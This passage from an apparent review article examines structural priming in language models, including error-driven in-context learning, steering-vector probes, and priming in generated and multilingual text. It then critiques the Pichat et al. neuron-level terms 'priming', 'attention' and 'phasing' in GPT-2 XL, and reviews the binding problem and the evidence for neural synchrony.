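| Llama-2-13B | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* |

A slope of −0.1 means that going from a verb that never takes the prepositional pattern to one that always does would lower the preference by 0.1. All the models showed ordinary priming, but only the larger ones showed a clear inverse frequency effect. Without pronouns, the slopes for the larger models were also negative, but all the intervals included zero. Pronoun recipients are more common in web text, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn better in context from the kinds of sentence they have seen most often.

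They concluded that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. The evidence that the effect grows with size comes mostly from comparing GPT-2 with the newer models, but these also differ in their training data. GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of Llama-2-13B, yet its slope after double-object primes was no steeper than Llama's. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only an error signal could produce the effect, and Jumelet and colleagues' suggestion about human writing is a possible alternative explanation.

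### Looking for the error signal inside a model

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) then looked for the error signal itself. They used steering vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activity in one context and add to its activity in another. If a steering vector carries what the model learned from the prime, adding it should have the same effect as the prime.

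To extract the vectors, they gave the model several sentences with the same verb and the same structure. They recorded the residual stream at one layer at the verb of the last sentence, before the model had settled on a pattern. They averaged the recordings from ten such sequences to get one steering vector. They made 50 vectors for each combination of verb and structure, or 2,200 for each layer tested.

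They then gave the model a new sentence with no prime and added a steering vector to the residual stream at the verb. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 10 did not reliably cause priming. For most verbs, vectors from prepositional and double-object sentences could shift the preference in the same direction. From layer 15 onward, the vectors produced the expected priming effect for all 22 verbs. Two Llama 3 models gave similar results.

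The next step was to edit the verb bias in the vectors. The researchers trained a probe to read the bias from each vector and then made the smallest change that would give the probe a different reading. For a simple linear probe with weights β, this change is

change to the vector = (desired reading − current reading) / (length of β)² × β

In an invented two-number example, β is (0.3, 0.4), so its squared length is 0.25. Lowering the reading from 0.8 to 0.2 requires a change of −0.6 / 0.25 × (0.3, 0.4) = (−0.72, −0.96). The researchers first reduced the vectors to their 50 main dimensions, then used a version of this calculation suited to values between 0 and 1.

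Before editing, vectors from verbs that favour the prepositional pattern pushed the model further towards that pattern. When the researchers reversed each verb's bias, turning 0.8 into 0.2, the relationship reversed too. When they gave all verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The model therefore uses information about verb bias. The edits had an effect as early as layer 5, well before the vectors caused reliable priming.

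But the slope for the unedited vectors was positive, the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. This may be partly because the researchers recorded each vector at the verb itself, so it probably contained the verb's usual preference regardless of what the model had learned from the earlier sentences.

Finally, they looked for an error signal, which they defined as

error = verb's prepositional bias − 1 after a prepositional prime
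error = verb's prepositional bias − 0 after a double-object prime

For a verb with a bias of 0.8, the error is −0.2 after the expected prepositional prime and 0.8 after the surprising double-object one. The researchers could read this error from the vectors, and editing it shifted the model's preference by graded amounts from layer 15 onward, much as error-driven learning would. But without editing, the error did not produce the inverse frequency effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain an error signal that the model does not use when it chooses a structure.

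It is uncertain whether an error signal is even present. By this definition, the error is always negative after a prepositional prime and positive after a double-object one, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the prime's structure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that structure partly dominates their measure.

The follow-up does not contradict the first paper's behavioural finding, because larger models still show the inverse frequency effect when they read an actual prime. But it weakens the inference that they do so by computing an error and learning from it, since the most direct search for that process did not find it. The process might take place elsewhere, because the vectors came only from the verb, and a reader of "gave the book" cannot be sure of the structure until later in the sentence. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that adding a vector may capture something like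 transient activation, while error-driven learning might change how the model's feed-forward blocks process later text.

### Priming in text that models write

People in Bock's experiment produced their own sentences, whereas the models in these studies only assigned probabilities to sentences that researchers had written. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested seven models by having them complete openings such as "The student sent the…". The models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. A BERT-based classifier sorted the completions into prepositional, double-object and other sentences.

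| What came before the opening | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A prime with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A prime with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A prime with the same structure and a shared noun | 33.3% | 21.2% |

The table gives averages over the seven models. The fairest comparison is between primes with the same structure as the completion and primes with the other structure, because both kinds make the models more likely to write about someone giving something to someone. Same-structure primes raised prepositional completions by 7.4 percentage points and double-object completions by only 4.7, but the relative increase was 37% for prepositional completions, while double-object completions more than doubled.

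Whether the rarer structure shows more priming depends on the measure. Pucci and colleagues regard the relative increase as consistent with the inverse frequency effect. The relative increase is also better for comparison with the earlier model studies, because those studies used differences between log probabilities, which also measure ratios.

In the last row of the table, the opening reused a person from the prime, as in "…gave a toy to a man. The man sent the…". Pucci and colleagues call these contexts coherent. Coherence made double-object completions more common in every model, most of all in Qwen3-8B, where they rose from 10.1% to 28.2%. Prepositional completions increased less, and the increase was not significant in one model, Gemma-2-9B. Every coherent context also repeated a word, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a connected story from that of repetition. Completions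 that followed the prime's structure also shared more words with the prime, even when the context was not coherent.

The researchers labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand, and these gave weaker results. In unrelated contexts, the only significant comparison was for Phi-2, which wrote prepositional sentences 22% of the time after a matching prime and 6% with no prime. Double-object sentences increased by only one or two percentage points. Coherent contexts raised them from 7% to 21% in one model and from 4% to 18% in another. With 100 completions in each condition, the sample was too small to detect modest effects. The classifier also missed over a third of the double-object sentences that people had identified, but this should have lowered the counts in every condition rather than created a difference between them.

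Pucci and colleagues did not give people the same openings, but Sinclair and others compared people and models more directly in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Memory and Language*. According to Pucci and colleagues, the article found that models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared small words, and that the effects on individual sentences could even go in different directions in people and models. Similar averages can therefore hide different responses to the same sentences. The first result fits the earlier finding that repeated small words influence models more than people.

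### Priming between languages

Priming across languages largely avoids the problem of repeated words. Bilinguals who have just read a prepositional sentence in Dutch are more likely to produce one in English. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) tested seven multilingual models on the sentences from eight such experiments, using the same kind of preference measure as Zhou and colleagues.

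| Human experiment | Structure | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | Prepositional or double-object | 6 of 7 |
| English to Dutch | Prepositional or double-object | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch to English | "The boy's scarf" or "the scarf of the boy" | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish to English | Active or passive | 4 of 7 |
| German to English | Prepositional or double-object | 1 of 7 |
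| English to German | Prepositional or double-object | 2 of 7 |
| Greek to English | Active or passive | 5 of 7 |
| Polish to English | Active or passive | 4 of 7 |

All the significant effects were in the same direction as in people. The effects with German were small, as they were in the original human experiment. The Greek result is especially informative because, of the seven models, only the five that had learned Greek showed priming. The Dutch and Polish results are harder to interpret, since four of the models were not deliberately trained on either language and still showed most of the effects. Perhaps stray Dutch and Polish text in the training data was enough, or the models relied on similarities to languages they knew.

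Another experiment suggests that structure alone may not be enough. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each on one of 15 first languages, and added English either from the start or later. They then tested whether the models preferred a grammatical English sentence to an ungrammatical one after a prime, which was the grammatical sentence translated into the first language. Primes in languages with grammar similar to English, such as German and French, tended to help, while primes in more distant languages, such as Japanese and Korean, tended to lead the models to prefer the ungrammatical sentence.

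When Issam and colleagues replaced the translation with a sentence that tested the same point of grammar in different words, the new sentence was hardly more effective as a prime than an unrelated one. Structure seemed to transfer only when the sentences shared content. This shows that cross-language influence can have sources other than an abstract pattern. It does not contradict the findings of Michaelov and colleagues, who measured a choice between two grammatical patterns. By switching off parts of the network, Issam and colleagues traced the influence to attention in the later layers rather than to the feed-forward neurons. This makes sense if the model has to bring information forward from the prime.

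### When the prime is no longer available

Structural priming can change how people produce language even after they forget the prime sentence. Patients with anterograde amnesia quickly forget new facts but can still learn skills, such as playing a new piece on the piano. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2008 study by Ferreira and others in which such patients had trouble remembering the prime sentences but still showed structural priming.

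Unlike people, a model that reads a prime in its context has what Oh and Linzen (2026) describe as near-perfect short-term memory and can recall exact words from many pages earlier, but the priming does not carry over to a new context.

Priming can fade in a language model even though the model still has perfect access to the prime. When Sinclair and colleagues put three short sentences such as "he did remain" between prime and target, priming in GPT-2 Large fell sharply for prepositional and double-object sentences. In people, it can last through ten sentences. The effect may fade in the model because recent sentences are usually a better guide to the next one.

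Fine-tuning more closely resembles what happens in the patients. After training on a single prime, GPT-2 Small showed priming with no prime in its context, because the training had changed its parameters. This matches the implicit learning theory in both mechanism and persistence, partly because the researchers chose to train the model on its errors. In ordinary use, a language model does not update its parameters after each sentence.

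The purpose of priming also differs between people and language models. According to the implicit learning theory, priming in people is a side effect of continually adjusting to the language around them, which would help them adapt to new speakers and situations. A model primed in context gains no lasting knowledge, but its predictions improve because people tend to repeat sentence patterns in the texts it predicts.

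Researchers could imitate amnesia more closely by letting a model read a prime and several unrelated sentences, then blocking all attention to the prime. Any remaining priming would have to come from information the model had copied to the later sentences before the block.

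## Priming, attention and phasing as names for the parts of a neuron's sum

In experiments on word and sentence priming, earlier text changes the response to later text. *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2024) uses "priming" on a much smaller scale, for the activation that one neuron passes to another. It calls the strength of the connection between the two neurons "attention", and the summing of several inputs that respond to the same token "phasing".

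### The proposal

Pichat and colleagues name three parts of a neuron's weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and compare each with a process in people.

| Part of the calculation | Name | Neutral label | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the activation of an input neuron | Categorical priming | Effect X | Activation spreading between related concepts |
| w, the connection weight | Categorical attention | Effect W | Focusing on relevant information and filtering out the rest |
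| Σ, the adding up of the products | Categorical phasing | Effect Σ | Signals that coincide, as in brain synchrony |

They call all three "categorical" because they treat each neuron as a category of tokens. A neuron that responds to "lawsuit", "plaintiff" and "defendant" would stand for something like legal terms. The more strongly a token activates the neuron, the more it belongs to the category. Some neurons respond to tokens that a person would not see as connected, and the researchers call these categories "alien".

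The argument for "priming" is that activation in one layer affects activation in the next, much as activation is supposed to spread from "bread" to "butter" in human memory. For "attention", the argument is that weights control how much information a neuron takes from each input. A large weight gives an input a strong influence, a weight near zero filters it out, and a negative weight inhibits the neuron. Pichat and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Gérard Vergnaud, who held that people pick out only the properties of a situation that matter for what they are doing.

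They present the terms as "heuristic or analogical bridges" between human and artificial intelligence, and warn against treating algorithms as human or confusing behaviour with cognition. They hope this kind of explanation will eventually help prevent errors such as hallucinations and biased answers.

### The study of GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues tested the proposal on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They chose it partly because Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published its neurons' activations and connection weights in 2023. They used only the first two layers (0 and 1), which have 6,400 neurons each.

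For every neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, which this section calls its top tokens. For every neuron in layer 1, they also took its strongest inputs, the ten layer 0 neurons with the highest connection weights to it. They then tested whether a token's activation in a layer 1 neuron rises with each of three measures. The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

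| Name | Measure for each token | Correlation with activation in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Its activation, summed over the ten strongest inputs | 0.94 |
| Attention | The connection weights, summed over those inputs that also have it as a top token | 0.999 |
| Phasing | The number of those inputs that also have it as a top token | 0.989 |

They also calculated the phasing correlation separately for each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1. The mean was 0.976, and the correlation was positive in 99.45% of the neurons.

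Two more results concern attention. The higher an input's weight ranked among the ten, the more top tokens it shared with the layer 1 neuron (0.989 again). The shared tokens also covered a wider range of activation in the layer 1 neuron (0.988). Pichat and colleagues connect the wider range with Nosofsky's generalized context model, a theory of how people sort things into categories. In that theory, attending to a property makes differences in it count for more. Suppose two shapes differ by 1 in size and 3 in colour. If a person gives both properties a weight of 0.5, the shapes are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 apart, and size accounts for one quarter of the distance. If the weights are 0.9 for size and 0.1 for colour, the distance falls to 1.2, and size accounts for three quarters of it.

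Finally, the researchers used all three measures in one regression to predict a token's rank in the layer 1 neuron. The standardised coefficients, which put the measures on a common scale, were 0.86 for phasing, 0.65 for priming and 0.56 for attention. The researchers took this to suggest that the three contribute to a similar degree. But they call the regression "illustrative only", because the errors did not meet the method's assumptions and they suspected that the three measures were highly correlated.

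### Weapons and kitchen utensils

To illustrate phasing, Pichat and colleagues describe two input neurons. The top tokens of one are words for weapons, such as "gun", "bomb", "sword", "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver". The top tokens of the other are words for kitchen utensils, such as "spatula", "colander", "mixer", "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver". A neuron that receives both inputs should respond most strongly to "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver", which are on both lists. The researchers call this a categorical intersection.

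They don't give numbers for this example, so suppose that the weapons neuron has a connection weight of 0.6 and the kitchen neuron 0.5, and that each has an activation of 2 for its own top tokens and 0 for all others.

| Token | Weighted sum | Priming measure | Attention measure | Phasing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gun | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| spatula | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
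| knife | 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 | 4 | 1.1 | 2 |

Whether the result is an intersection depends on the constant that the neuron adds to the sum. The proposal has no name for this constant. If it is −1.5, the totals are −0.3 for "gun", −0.5 for "spatula" and 0.7 for "knife". If the neuron then turns negative numbers into zero, it responds only to "knife". (GPT-2 uses a smoother function with a similar effect.) If the constant is 0, the neuron responds to all three tokens, but most strongly to "knife".

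Pichat and colleagues use a separate term, complementation, for cases where different inputs contribute different tokens, and they attribute it to attention. One input might contribute "manager" and another the football managers "Wenger" and "Klopp". In the invented example, though, changing only the constant switches the result between complementation and intersection.

"Mortar" raises a different problem, because it has two meanings. The study used each token's average activation over many texts, so the weapons neuron could respond to "mortar" only in battle reports and the kitchen neuron only in recipes. "Mortar" would then count as a case of phasing even though the two neurons never responded to the same occurrence of it.

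The list of ways tokens can complement each other is also so broad that almost any pair would fit. It includes related words, opposites, tokens that share letters or a sound, tokens of the same length, and "alien" pairs with no visible connection, such as "manager" and "ID". The researchers offer these only as illustrations.

### How much follows from the arithmetic

If a weight is positive and everything else stays the same, a larger input must produce a larger sum. The study selected the inputs with the highest weights, so activation in layer 1 was likely to rise with activation in those inputs. This was not guaranteed, because ten neurons are only 0.16% of layer 0 and the other inputs could have outweighed them. Even so, the correlation does not show that the ten inputs caused the activation in layer 1. Neurons in both layers receive information about the token itself, so "lawsuit" might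 activate a neuron in each layer even if the two were not connected.

The three measures also overlap. In the table above, all three are highest for "knife" because both inputs have it as a top token. Attention and phasing overlap the most. A connection's weight is the same for every token, so within one neuron the attention measure can differ between tokens only because different inputs, or different numbers of inputs, share them. If all ten weights were equal, attention and phasing would rank the tokens identically.

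The regression results are another sign of this overlap. Pichat and colleagues report that phasing explains 74% of the variation in rank, attention 75% and priming 54%. These add up to 203%, but the total could not exceed 100% if the three were independent.

The wider range of activation for strongly connected inputs may have a similar explanation. These inputs share more tokens with the layer 1 neuron, and a larger group of tokens usually has a wider range. If activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two randomly chosen tokens would be 0.33 apart on average, while the highest and lowest of five would be 0.67 apart. The researchers would have to compare groups of the same size to test whether the weight itself widens the range.

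### Averages and individual neurons

The correlations of 0.94 and 0.999 seem to compare averages over thousands of neurons. Pichat and colleagues describe taking the average of each measure at each of the 100 ranks, from the most weakly to the most strongly activated top token. Averaging cancels out noise, so a weak relationship in each neuron can look almost perfect. If the correlation in each of n neurons is r, and the noise is independent, then

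correlation between averages = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / n)

With an r of 0.1 and 6,400 neurons, this is 0.1 / √(0.01 + 0.99 / 6,400), or about 0.99. In a single neuron, a correlation of 0.1 would mean the measure explains only 1% of the variation between tokens. An r of 0.034 would be enough to produce the 0.94 reported for priming.

These figures don't prove that the relationships in individual neurons are this weak, and real neurons may not have independent noise. But Pichat and colleagues report that the trend was less pronounced in the single neurons they plotted as examples of priming and attention. Correlations between averages can establish a general trend, but they don't measure how well priming or attention predicts what any one neuron responds to.

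This objection does not apply to the phasing result for separate neurons, but that result's mean of 0.976 is puzzling for another reason. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same pairs of neurons, reports that 86% of the strongest connections link neurons that share fewer than six of their 100 top tokens. With so little overlap, many tokens must have the same phasing count, which limits how high the correlation can be.

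Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each of which shares five of the neuron's top 100 tokens, and no token is shared by more than one input. Then 50 tokens have a count of 1 and the other 50 have a count of 0. Even if every shared token had a higher activation than every unshared one, the rank correlation would be only 0.87, because the count can't predict the order within each half.

A mean correlation of 0.976 would therefore be hard to reach with individual tokens. The researchers may have first averaged the activation of all tokens with the same count. If tokens shared by no, one, two and three inputs had average activations of 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, the correlation would be exactly 1, however much individual tokens varied. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The correlation was positive in nearly every neuron, so tokens shared by more of the strongest inputs tend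 to have higher activation.

### The inputs that the connection weights leave out

In a simple network, a connection weight is a single number that links two neurons. In a transformer, a neuron in layer 0 has no direct connection to a neuron in layer 1. It adds a vector to the residual stream, and the later neuron reads the stream. The weights that Bills and colleagues published are therefore calculations of how much the vector added by one neuron matches what the other reads:

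connection weight = sum over k of (outₖ × gₖ × inₖ)

In GPT-2 XL, *k* runs from 1 to 1,600, the length of the residual stream's vector. The vector *out* is what the earlier neuron adds to the stream, *in* is the vector of weights that the later neuron applies to the stream, and *g* is a set of scaling factors learned in training. For example, if the vectors had only three numbers each, with *out* = (1, 2, 0), *g* = (1, 0.5, 1) and *in* = (0.4, 0.6, −1), the connection weight would be (1 × 1 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (0 × 1 × −1) = 1.

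This is a reasonable measure of the connection between two neurons, but the neurons in layer 0 are only one source of what a layer 1 neuron reads:

sum in a layer 1 neuron = layer 0 neurons + token and position vectors + attention heads in layers 0 and 1 + constant

*Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) describes the same model as having 25 attention heads per layer, so 50 heads contribute to this sum. The model also rescales the stream for each token before passing it to the neuron. The same activation in layer 0 can therefore have a larger or smaller effect depending on what else is in the stream. The sum that Pichat and colleagues analyse includes only the first of these sources.

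To test how much a neuron's response to "knife" depends on its strongest inputs, researchers could set the ten strongest to zero and measure how much the response falls. For comparison, they could instead set to zero ten neurons that also respond to "knife" but connect only weakly to that neuron. If the response fell much further in the first case, the strength of the connections would explain more than the fact that the neurons respond to the same word.

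### How well the names fit

Priming requires two stimuli, such as "bread" followed by "butter". In this study, the same token activates both neurons, and no earlier word is involved. Spreading activation is a closer comparison, since that theory also describes activation passing along weighted links. But every layered network passes activation forward, so calling this priming would mean that every layered network primes whenever it processes an input.

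A neuron could show priming in the psychological sense by responding more strongly to "butter" after "bread" than after "table". The neurons in a transformer work on each position separately, so "bread" can affect a neuron's response to "butter" only through the attention heads. The study could not have detected this kind of priming, because its connection weights leave out the heads and its data average each token's activation over all the texts in which the token appeared.

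Calling the connection weights "attention" has a similar problem. Posner's cues changed people's responses from one trial to the next, whereas connection weights stay the same after training. A weight is more like the strength of a link between two concepts in memory, which belongs to the theory of priming. *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) itself describes the weights as regularities the network learned in training.

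The generalized context model provides the best case for calling a weight "attention". If two tokens differ by 0.3 in one input, a weight of 2 turns this into a difference of 0.6 in the neuron's sum, just as attention in that model stretches the differences in a property. The calculations are similar, but that theory is meant to explain how people change what they attend to when they have to sort the same objects differently, and a fixed weight cannot change with the task.

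The name "attention" can also be confused with a transformer's attention heads. A later paper, *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025), describes attention heads before reporting that the strongest inputs were selected by "attention weight values". Readers who know transformers would take this to mean the weights of the heads, but the selection used the connection weights between neurons.

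"Phasing" is less likely to mislead, because few readers will have strong expectations about it. But it conveys little that "addition" doesn't. The neuron adds up all its inputs, whether or not they share a top token.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this kind of naming in an essay called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He wrote that programmers would call part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then they and their readers would assume that it did what its name suggested. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed that programmers instead use a meaningless label such as G0034, then try to convince people that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

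Pichat and colleagues already have neutral labels for their three effects, so McDermott's test is easy to apply. Effect X means that a neuron's activation tends to be higher when its strongest inputs are more active. Effect W means that it tends to be higher when the inputs that share the token have larger connection weights, and effect Σ means that it tends to be higher when more inputs share the token. Described this way, the results are informative about GPT-2 XL but give no reason to think of human priming or attention.

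Pichat and colleagues could reply that they never claimed the processes were identical, and that an analogy can be useful before anyone has shown that it is accurate. For example, analogies with people suggested the designs of Bahdanau's translation network and of Timkey and Linzen's model with a single retrieval per word, and the researchers could build and test both designs. Whether priming, attention and phasing are useful in the same way depends on what the team has done with them since.

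### What the later studies found

In their next papers, Pichat and colleagues studied what happens to a neuron's category when the next layer uses it. They use the term "clipping" to mean that a layer 1 neuron takes over only some of an input neuron's top tokens. In one example, the tokens it took over included "reimburse", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare", all to do with health insurance, while the input neuron's other top tokens were more varied.

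To test whether such groups are usually more uniform than the categories they come from, the researchers measured how similar the tokens' vectors were. They analysed 9,007 groups with at least six tokens. With GPT-2 XL's own vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.54 within the groups and 0.40 among all the input neuron's top tokens, and the groups were more uniform in 95% of cases. With BERT's vectors, the difference was much smaller (0.91 against 0.89), and the groups were more uniform in 68% of cases.

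This result is more interesting than the original correlations because it does not follow directly from the formula for a neuron. But tokens that activate two neurons meet two conditions instead of one, so we should expect them to have more in common whether or not the neurons are connected. Comparing them with tokens that activate two unconnected neurons would show whether the connection matters.

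Pichat and colleagues next studied how a neuron combines the tokens it takes from several inputs. Neuron 121 in layer 1 responds to words for unproven claims. "Claim" and "allegedly" are among the top tokens of three of its inputs, and "purported" and "reportedly" are among those of two. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the neurons, and it labeled one of these inputs "legal concepts" and another "document elements". This is a clearer case of phasing than the weapons and utensils example, because it comes from actual neurons.

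However, several of the statistical tests in the restructuring paper were too easy to pass. One hypothesis was that the tokens a neuron takes over do not have similar activations in the input neuron. The researchers counted it as confirmed when the average difference between these tokens was larger than the smallest quarter of differences among all the top tokens. This happened in 88% of cases, but most randomly chosen groups would also pass, since their average difference should be close to the overall average.

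Another hypothesis was that categories change from one layer to the next. GPT-4o sorted each neuron's top tokens into five groups by meaning, and tokens within a layer 0 group were nearly always more similar to one another than to tokens in a layer 1 group. Sorting tokens by similarity should produce this result even if the categories hardly changed.

The same paper calls priming and phasing "theoretically independent", although the original study reports a suspicion that its measures were highly correlated. Both can be right. The two ideas are different because a token can strongly activate one input and no others. But the original priming measure adds up activation over all ten inputs, so it rises with the number of inputs that respond.

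### Attention within a neuron

Pichat and colleagues then used "attention" in a sense other than connection weights, asking whether the strength of a neuron's response distinguishes between the kinds of token it responds to. A neuron for sports might, for example, respond most strongly to football terms, less to tennis terms and least to the names of stadiums. Other neurons could then pick out the football terms from the strength of that response alone.

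The researchers divided each neuron's top tokens into five groups with similar vectors and tested whether the groups differed in average activation. The differences were significant in 21% of the 2,194 neurons tested in layer 0 and 31% of the 2,192 in layer 1. Chance would produce about 5%, so there is some relationship between vector similarity and activation, but most neurons showed no significant difference. When GPT-4o formed the groups instead, the figures were 18% and 30%.

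The researchers also report a large average difference between the groups with the highest and lowest activation. But they had first ranked the groups by activation, so even random groups would have shown a gap.

The groups' activation ranges also overlapped heavily. For each group sorted by GPT-4o, the researchers counted how many of the neuron's top tokens had activations between the group's lowest and highest. On average, this count was 4.5 to 5.1 times the size of the group. With five groups of equal size, a ratio of 5 would mean that each group covered the whole range, so one could tell very little about a token's group from its activation.

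When the researchers instead divided the top tokens into quarters by activation, the most strongly activated quarter was slightly more uniform in meaning. The average cosine rose from 0.35 in the lowest quarter to 0.39 in the highest in layer 0, and from 0.38 to 0.43 in layer 1. Pichat and colleagues call the relationship "tenuous" and limit it to tokens with very high activation, but they still interpret it as a threshold above which the neuron's selective attention begins. They did not test for a threshold, and the rise from quarter to quarter was gradual, though steepest at the end.

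Studying only the top 100 tokens may have hidden a stronger relationship, since activations vary much less among those tokens than across all tokens. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Haider and others in which different concepts activated the same neuron to different degrees, with little overlap. That work used text classification tasks and other language models, so the two results need not conflict.

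The polysemy paper also illustrates McDermott's worry. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of dogs and the concept of democracy. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Pichat and colleagues propose instead that each neuron forms a space whose dimensions come from the categories of its input neurons, and that attention within the neuron identifies the region where these dimensions intersect, which they consider critical to how well the model works. The relationship they had described as tenuous two months earlier is now central to their theory.

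The studies of clipping, restructuring and attention within a neuron all used the same two early layers of GPT-2 XL. Early layers are the most closely tied to individual tokens, so the results may not hold deeper in the model, where neurons respond more to context. No group outside the team appears to have repeated any of this work, although the activations and connection weights published by Bills and colleagues are publicly available.

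## Phasing compared with synchronised firing in the brain

The word "phasing" suggests a comparison with synchrony in the brain, where neurons fire at the same time. Neuroscientists proposed synchrony as the solution to a particular problem, so the comparison depends on whether adding up a neuron's inputs could also solve that problem.

### The binding problem

When someone looks at a blue T next to a brown R, some neurons respond to the colours and others to the shapes. The neurons for blue, brown, T and R would all be active, but they would be just as active if the T were brown and the R blue. How the brain keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape is an example of the binding problem.

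People sometimes match a colour to the wrong object. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt in which people briefly saw two digits with coloured letters between them. Their main task was to report the digits. When they also reported the letters, they sometimes gave one letter the colour of another, for instance reporting a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R. The image generator DALL·E 2 made similar mistakes, drawing a red zebra and a blue giraffe when the prompt asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe.

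The brain has some neurons that respond only to a particular combination of features, such as a blue T, but it can't have one for every combination because there are far more possible combinations than neurons. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that neurons use timing instead. A neuron's firing rate would show how strongly its feature is present, and the timing of its spikes would show which object the feature belongs to. The neurons for "blue" and "T" would fire together, and those for "brown" and "R" would fire together at other moments.

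### The cat experiment and its critics

The best-known evidence for binding by synchrony comes from a 1989 experiment by Wolf Singer's group on anaesthetised cats. The researchers recorded from pairs of sites in the visual cortex, about 7 millimetres apart in the most striking cases, while bars of light moved across the parts of the scene to which those sites responded. Firing at the two sites was most closely correlated when one long bar crossed both parts, less so when two separate bars moved the same way, and least when the bars moved in opposite directions.

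Shadlen and Movshon (1999) point out in *Synchrony Unbound* that the original report showed this pattern in only two cases. The long bar also stimulated the neurons between the two sites, which could have increased the correlation without any binding. Many real objects have edges with different orientations, yet synchrony was weak or absent when the orientations differed.

They also doubted that the brain could read such a signal. Suppose ten neurons each fire ten times a second at random. The chance that at least three other spikes follow a given spike within 5 milliseconds is only 1.4%, so four spikes close together would be informative. But roughly 1,000 nearby neurons directly excite a typical neuron in the cortex, and at the same firing rate, about 50 of their spikes would arrive every 5 milliseconds by chance. The rhythm would also limit the number of objects. At 40 cycles a second,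 each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. If spikes within 5 to 10 milliseconds of each other count as simultaneous, each cycle has room for only two to five groups.

Even if the brain could read the signal, synchrony would only mark which features belong together, and some other process would have to work that out first. Shadlen and Movshon concluded that the theory was untenable as proposed.

### Where the hypothesis stands now

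Later experiments mostly support the critics. Roelfsema describes one in which monkeys followed one curve with their attention while ignoring another, which required them to group the parts of the first curve and separate them from the second. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves, and in one monkey the neurons did not synchronise at all. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) likewise found that the synchrony of spikes in a motion-sensitive area depended little on whether features were grouped.

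Synchrony may also have little effect on the neurons that receive the spikes. Histed and Maunsell used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex of mice, producing the same number of extra spikes either in a burst of a few milliseconds or spread over 100 milliseconds. The mice detected both equally well.

Roelfsema argues that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all neurons that respond to one object, which corresponds to attending to that object. When monkeys followed a curve, the increase in firing spread along it. On this account, the brain can bind only one new combination of features at a time, whereas synchrony would allow several at once.

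Defenders of synchrony have narrowed or revised the hypothesis. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* replies that synchronised firing comes in short bouts and does not require a sustained rhythm. This answers objections about how rare and unstable the rhythms are, but does not explain the result with the curves.

Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, defend a more local role for synchrony. Critics had objected that synchrony weakens with distance and that its rhythm varies with contrast, but Karimian and colleagues argue that both properties are useful because nearby and similar parts of an image often belong together. In their experiment, eight people judged whether a rectangle hidden in a texture was upright or on its side. They did best when the rectangle's elements were close together and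 similar in contrast, the conditions under which oscillators synchronised in a model of the visual cortex. When the model's synchrony was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled.

Differences in firing rate within the model also predicted people's answers, though less strongly, and the researchers did not record brain activity. The experiment is therefore consistent with synchrony grouping nearby parts of an image, but it is not evidence that synchrony joins colours to shapes across distant areas of the brain.

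### Why timing changes the sum

Whatever its role in the brain, synchrony could solve the binding problem in principle because the sum of two oscillations depends on their timing. If their sizes are a and b, then

size of the sum = √(a² + b² + 2ab × cos(phase difference))

Two oscillations of size 1 add up to 2 if they are in phase, 1.41 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0 if they are in opposite phase. Two ordinary activations of 1, with connection weights of 1, always add up to 2.

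Suppose a neuron receives input from the neurons for "blue" and "T", each with a weight of 1. In the invented scenes below, every feature has an activation of 1, and features of different objects are in opposite phase.

| Scene | Ordinary sum of "blue" and "T" | Sum with phases |
|---|---|---|
| Blue T and brown R | 2 | 2 |
| Brown T and blue R | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary neuron cannot distinguish the scenes from these two inputs alone. It would need other information, such as where each feature is or the output of a neuron that detects a particular combination of features. A negative weight can make ordinary inputs cancel out, but training fixes that weight, so the inputs would cancel in both scenes.

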